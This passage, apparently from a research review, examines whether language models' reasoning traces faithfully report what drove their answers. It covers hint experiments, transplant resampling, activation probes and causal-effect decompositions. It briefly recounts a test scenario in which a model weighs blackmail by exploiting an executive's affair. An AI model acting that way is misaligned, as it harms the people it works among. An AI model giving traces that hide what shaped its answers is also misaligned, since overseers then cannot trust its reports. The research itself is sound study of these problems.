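| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 70.5% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, another trace | 27.6% | 62.0% | 77.8% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 67.4% | 87.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

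In the blackmail scenario, resampled sentences changed the model's plan only 2.7 percentage points more often than handwritten ones, compared with 8.9 points in the whistleblowing scenario. The blackmail model ignored resampled sentences less often, but most of that difference came from cases in which it acknowledged the sentence and kept its plan.

A change of plan can be for the worse. In one case, the model was considering Johnson's passcode when the team inserted a handwritten question about whether this was the right approach. The model then turned to exploiting the affair. The judge counted this as a plan change, although the question was meant to discourage such behaviour. The table also has no row for unedited traces, and the model may often change its plan within a sentence or two without any insertion.

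On mathematics problems, the model ignored resampled sentences more often than any other kind, and handwritten sentences changed the plan most often. Resampled sentences still had the highest average score on a separate 0–5 scale of local effect, 3.84 compared with 3.49 for handwritten ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context than changes to a strategy. A handwritten "check the sign" can fit many solutions, while a useful objection to blackmail has to address the plan the model is considering. In the conference abstract, they claim an advantage for on-policy edits only in decision-making tasks.

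## Hinted questions: influences the reasoning does not mention

In the blackmail experiment, a reason stated in the traces seemed to have little effect on the models' decision. Conversely, something in the prompt, such as a name on a résumé, can change the answer without being mentioned in the trace. Hints on multiple-choice questions are easier to study because a researcher can add or remove the hint and knows which answer it favours.

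### Faithfulness and the hint test

A trace is faithful if it correctly reports what determined the answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, divide this into four conditions:

- *Causal relevance:* the steps matter, so reversing one would affect the answer.
- *Causal dependence:* the answer comes from the written reasoning and not from some other source.
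- *Completeness:* the trace includes every critical cause, though not every internal calculation.
- *Soundness:* the reasoning meets the usual standards, such as those of logic.

Soundness fits poorly here because a model that reasons badly but reports its reasoning accurately would fail the condition. Barez and colleagues say soundness isn't a strict requirement, but they also call the four conditions jointly necessary.

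In the standard test, researchers ask a model the same question with and without a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." If the hint changes the model's answer to B and the trace doesn't mention the hint, they count the trace as unfaithful.

How often models mention the hint varies widely across studies. Barez and colleagues cite one study in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the hint about 39% of the time and another in which it did so 59% of the time. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) added misleading sentences to medical questions. A 14-billion-parameter model took the false answer in 1,779 traces, and only 208 of these (12%) never mentioned the added sentence.

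### Moving the reasoning to a prompt without the hint

Macar and colleagues studied how an unmentioned hint affects the text of a trace. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B each of a set of MMLU questions 100 times with a professor's hint towards a wrong answer and 100 times without it. They kept 40 questions for which the hint raised the share of that answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they chose by hand one trace that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

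They then used a procedure called transplant resampling:

1. Cut the trace after sentence i.
2. Put the first i sentences after the same question, without the hint.
3. Let the model finish 100 times, and record how often it gives the hinted answer.

Repeating this for every sentence produces a curve. The hint is no longer in the prompt, so it can affect these continuations only through the copied sentences.

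In an invented example, the question is whether Canada (A) or Indonesia (B) has the longer coastline. The correct answer is Canada, but the hint favours Indonesia.

| Last sentence copied | Continuations that answer B | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | |
| I need to compare the coastlines. | 11% | +1 |
| Indonesia has more than 17,000 islands. | 24% | +13 |
| Each island adds to the coastline. | 37% | +13 |
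| Canada is larger, but much of it is inland. | 52% | +15 |
| Counting the islands, Indonesia should be ahead. | 80% | +28 |
| So the answer is B. | 99% | +19 |

The first four sentences are all true, but they raise the chance of the wrong answer from 10% to 52%. They are biased because they omit that Canada also has tens of thousands of islands. If the hint had acted at a single point, the chance might have stayed near 10% for several sentences and then jumped to 95%.

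In the real experiment, support for the hinted answer usually rose gradually, with no spike at any one sentence. The token "Wait", which often introduces a second thought, appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint.

### Invented reasons or biased reasoning?

Macar and colleagues call such traces "nudged reasoning". They think the model is still working out the answer, but the hint biases many small choices along the way, such as which fact to recall, how to present it and whether to backtrack. They prefer this account to reading the traces as rationalisations, where the model settles on the hinted answer and then makes up reasons for it. They accept that the reasoning is partly post hoc, because the hint pushes the model towards arguments for the hinted answer.

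The curves show that the same model, without the hint, becomes more likely to choose the hinted answer after reading the reasoning text. But reasons invented to support an answer chosen in advance could have this effect too, just as a lawyer who knows from the start which side to argue can write a brief that persuades the reader a little more with each paragraph.

Part of the rise also comes from how the traces were selected. Selecting traces by their final answer makes support for that answer grow on average, as with Bachmann and colleagues' successful traces. The same would happen with traces that reached the wrong answer without a hint, which Macar and colleagues could have transplanted for comparison. If the curves from hinted and unhinted traces looked alike, the hint would be changing how often the model takes a certain path, but not how the path unfolds.

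The hint may not have influenced some of the 40 traces. If a hint raises the share of traces that give an answer from 10% to 20%, about half of the traces with that answer would be expected without the hint, and nobody can tell which half by reading them. Choosing traces by hand may also have favoured those with a coherent argument, in which support for the answer is likely to build steadily.

The drop in the use of "Wait" is consistent with both readings. A nudged model might re-check the favoured answer less often, and a model that had already chosen that answer would have little reason to re-check it.

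Macar and colleagues also argue that the reasoning must be genuine because more than 80% of hints fail to change the answer. This is weak evidence, since a model could also decide at the outset to reject a hint. The failure rate also depends on the hint. When Linzmayer and Elhadad tested the same 14B model, simply stating that a wrong option was correct raised the share of responses choosing it from 12% to 73%.

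### The timing depends on the hint

Linzmayer and Elhadad repeated the transplant experiment on medical questions with two kinds of misleading sentence. One made a false clinical claim that supported a wrong option, and the other simply named the wrong option as the answer. For each kind, they took 20 traces that never mentioned the misleading sentence, cut them every four sentences, and sampled 30 continuations from each cut.

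They also ran the test in reverse, with traces in which the model had resisted the misleading sentence. They put the opening of each one into a prompt that contained the sentence, and measured how quickly support for the false answer fell. The table gives medians:

| | False claim | Bare answer |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the false answer reaches 50% | 35% of the way through | 72% of the way through |
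| Average support over the whole trace | 56% | 24% |
| In the reverse test, support falls to 50% | 29% of the way through | 55% of the way through |

With the professor's hint, as with the bare answer, support for the hinted option came late. Over most of such a trace, the model would usually have chosen another option if the hint had been removed. This looks less like a steady accumulation of bias than the curves from the MMLU questions do. The model may bring in the hinted answer near the end, or it may just tend to commit to an answer late. Linzmayer and Elhadad point out that they can't separate these explanations without traces from unaltered prompts.

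### Evidence from inside the model

If a model rationalises, its internal activity might reveal the answer before it writes anything. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, tested this on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's activations as input, and used only traces that didn't mention the hint. The probes predicted, before the first word of reasoning, whether the hint would change the answer. They did about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, did after reading the whole trace.

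This favours the rationalisation account, but the answer could have been predictable before the model settled on it. The probes may have detected that the model was unsure about the question, in which case a hint would be likely to change its answer.

Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to identify which option the hint had favoured. The probes were accurate at the start of the trace, close to chance in the middle, and accurate again near the end. The nudging account, in which the hint influences choices throughout, does not easily explain this dip. But each probe read the activity at only one token. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *Reasoning Theater* that simple single-token probes could barely predict a model's final answer, while probes that combined many tokens could. The information may therefore have been spread across the text. At the end of the trace, the probes for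 two of the models were accurate even when the model had not followed the hint, so a model can represent a hint without acting on it.

Boppana and colleagues' results, which don't involve hints, also suggest that the 14B model may be a poor guide to larger ones. On MMLU questions, their probes could read the final answer of the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 from early in the trace. For the smaller models derived from it, including the 14B one, the probes' accuracy stayed flat until late in the trace. A larger model may therefore settle on an answer to the same question much sooner, which would leave less reasoning for a hint to influence. On harder science questions, even the full model's answer emerged gradually.

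A simple check would be to have the model answer immediately after reading the hint. If it chose the hinted option as often as it does after reasoning, rationalisation would be the better explanation.

### How much of the effect passes through the text?

Like a name on a résumé, a hint can affect the answer directly as well as through the trace. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, separated these effects by combining each prompt with each trace. Let q be the question, h the hint, c a trace written without the hint and c_h one written with it. For the hinted answer B,

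direct effect = average of p(B | q + h, c) − p(B | q, c)

indirect effect = average of p(B | q, c_h) − p(B | q, c)

Suppose that the average probabilities of B are:

| | Trace written without the hint | Trace written with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt without the hint | 10% | 45% |
| Prompt with the hint | 25% | 60% |

The direct effect is 25 − 10 = 15 points, and the indirect effect is 45 − 10 = 35 points. Here they add up to the total effect of 50 points, but they don't have to.

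With a professor's hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the traces didn't mention the hint. The direct effect was usually larger than the indirect effect when a metadata tag gave the answer, but usually smaller when black squares marked the correct options in the examples and the suggested one in the question. For Qwen3-32B, the traces written with the metadata hint made the hinted answer less likely. These differences make it unlikely that one explanation fits every hint and model.

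An indirect effect doesn't prove that the reasoning was genuine, because a concluding sentence such as "the answer is B" could account for much of the effect, as in the résumé analysis. Transplanting only the early part of a trace gives better evidence, because that part usually doesn't include the conclusion.

Zaman and Srivastava also argue that a trace may omit a hint because it is incomplete, not because it misrepresents the reasoning. They sampled 128 traces per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k traces that followed the hint would mention it. For one model with the professor's hint, this chance was close to 90% at k = 16. But if every trace were equally likely to mention the hint, a 13% chance per trace would be enough to produce that figure, and someone who read a single trace would usually find no mention. Also, only 36% of the mentions reported by the judge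 were real, and the chance of at least one false report rises with k.

### Can text matter without explaining the model?

Barez and colleagues argue that even when a prompt contains no hint, a chain of thought can describe at most part of a model's process, because the model computes many things in parallel and the chain is a single sequence of sentences. They cite a study in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Internally, the model combined an approximate sum with something like a lookup table, but when asked about its method, it described adding digit by digit and carrying the one.

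Barez and colleagues worry that researchers overlook this gap. In their survey of 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025, a language model judged that 21.7% relied on traces as accounts of the model's computation. It judged the same of 14 of the 35 medical papers. Barez and colleagues want anyone who presents a trace as an explanation to test it first and report the result, but they don't recommend ignoring traces.

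Macar and colleagues reply that text can affect what a model does without explaining its internals. Du and colleagues cite a similar view that a trace is an "externalized computational state" rather than a message to a reader. When people add a column of numbers, the digits they carry affect the total but don't explain how they know that 7 + 8 = 15.

The two positions are closer than they appear. Barez and colleagues accept that a trace can be causally important without being faithful, and that this is more likely on difficult tasks. They also say rationalised traces violate causal relevance and dependence as well as completeness. The transplant results suggest, however, that many hinted traces do influence the answer, so the clearest failure of these traces is incompleteness. In the coastline example, the sentences about islands help produce the wrong answer, but the trace doesn't show why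 the model chose those facts.

### What a comparison reveals

Suppose a researcher samples 1,000 traces of the coastline question with the hint and 1,000 without it. The sentence about Indonesia's islands appears in 60% of the first set and 40% of the second. It is true and relevant, so nothing looks wrong in any single trace. If half of all prompts contain the hint, finding this sentence in a trace raises the probability that the prompt contained the hint only from 50% to 60%. But the 20-point difference between the two sets is far too large to be due to chance.

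Linzmayer and Elhadad's results show that a single trace may reveal little about what influenced it. They had GPT-4.1-mini rate how likely it was that something outside the medical evidence had influenced each trace. When the 14B model's trace mentioned the misleading sentence, GPT-4.1-mini rated it more suspicious than a clean trace 78% of the time. When the trace didn't mention the sentence, this fell to 59%, compared with 50% for guessing.

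By comparing enough traces with and without the hint, a researcher can find which steps the hint makes more or less common and measure those steps' effects, as in the résumé experiment. Nobody can see from one trace, for example, that the model would normally have written "Wait" more often. But the comparison requires a second prompt that differs only in the suspected influence, so the researcher has to think of that influence first.
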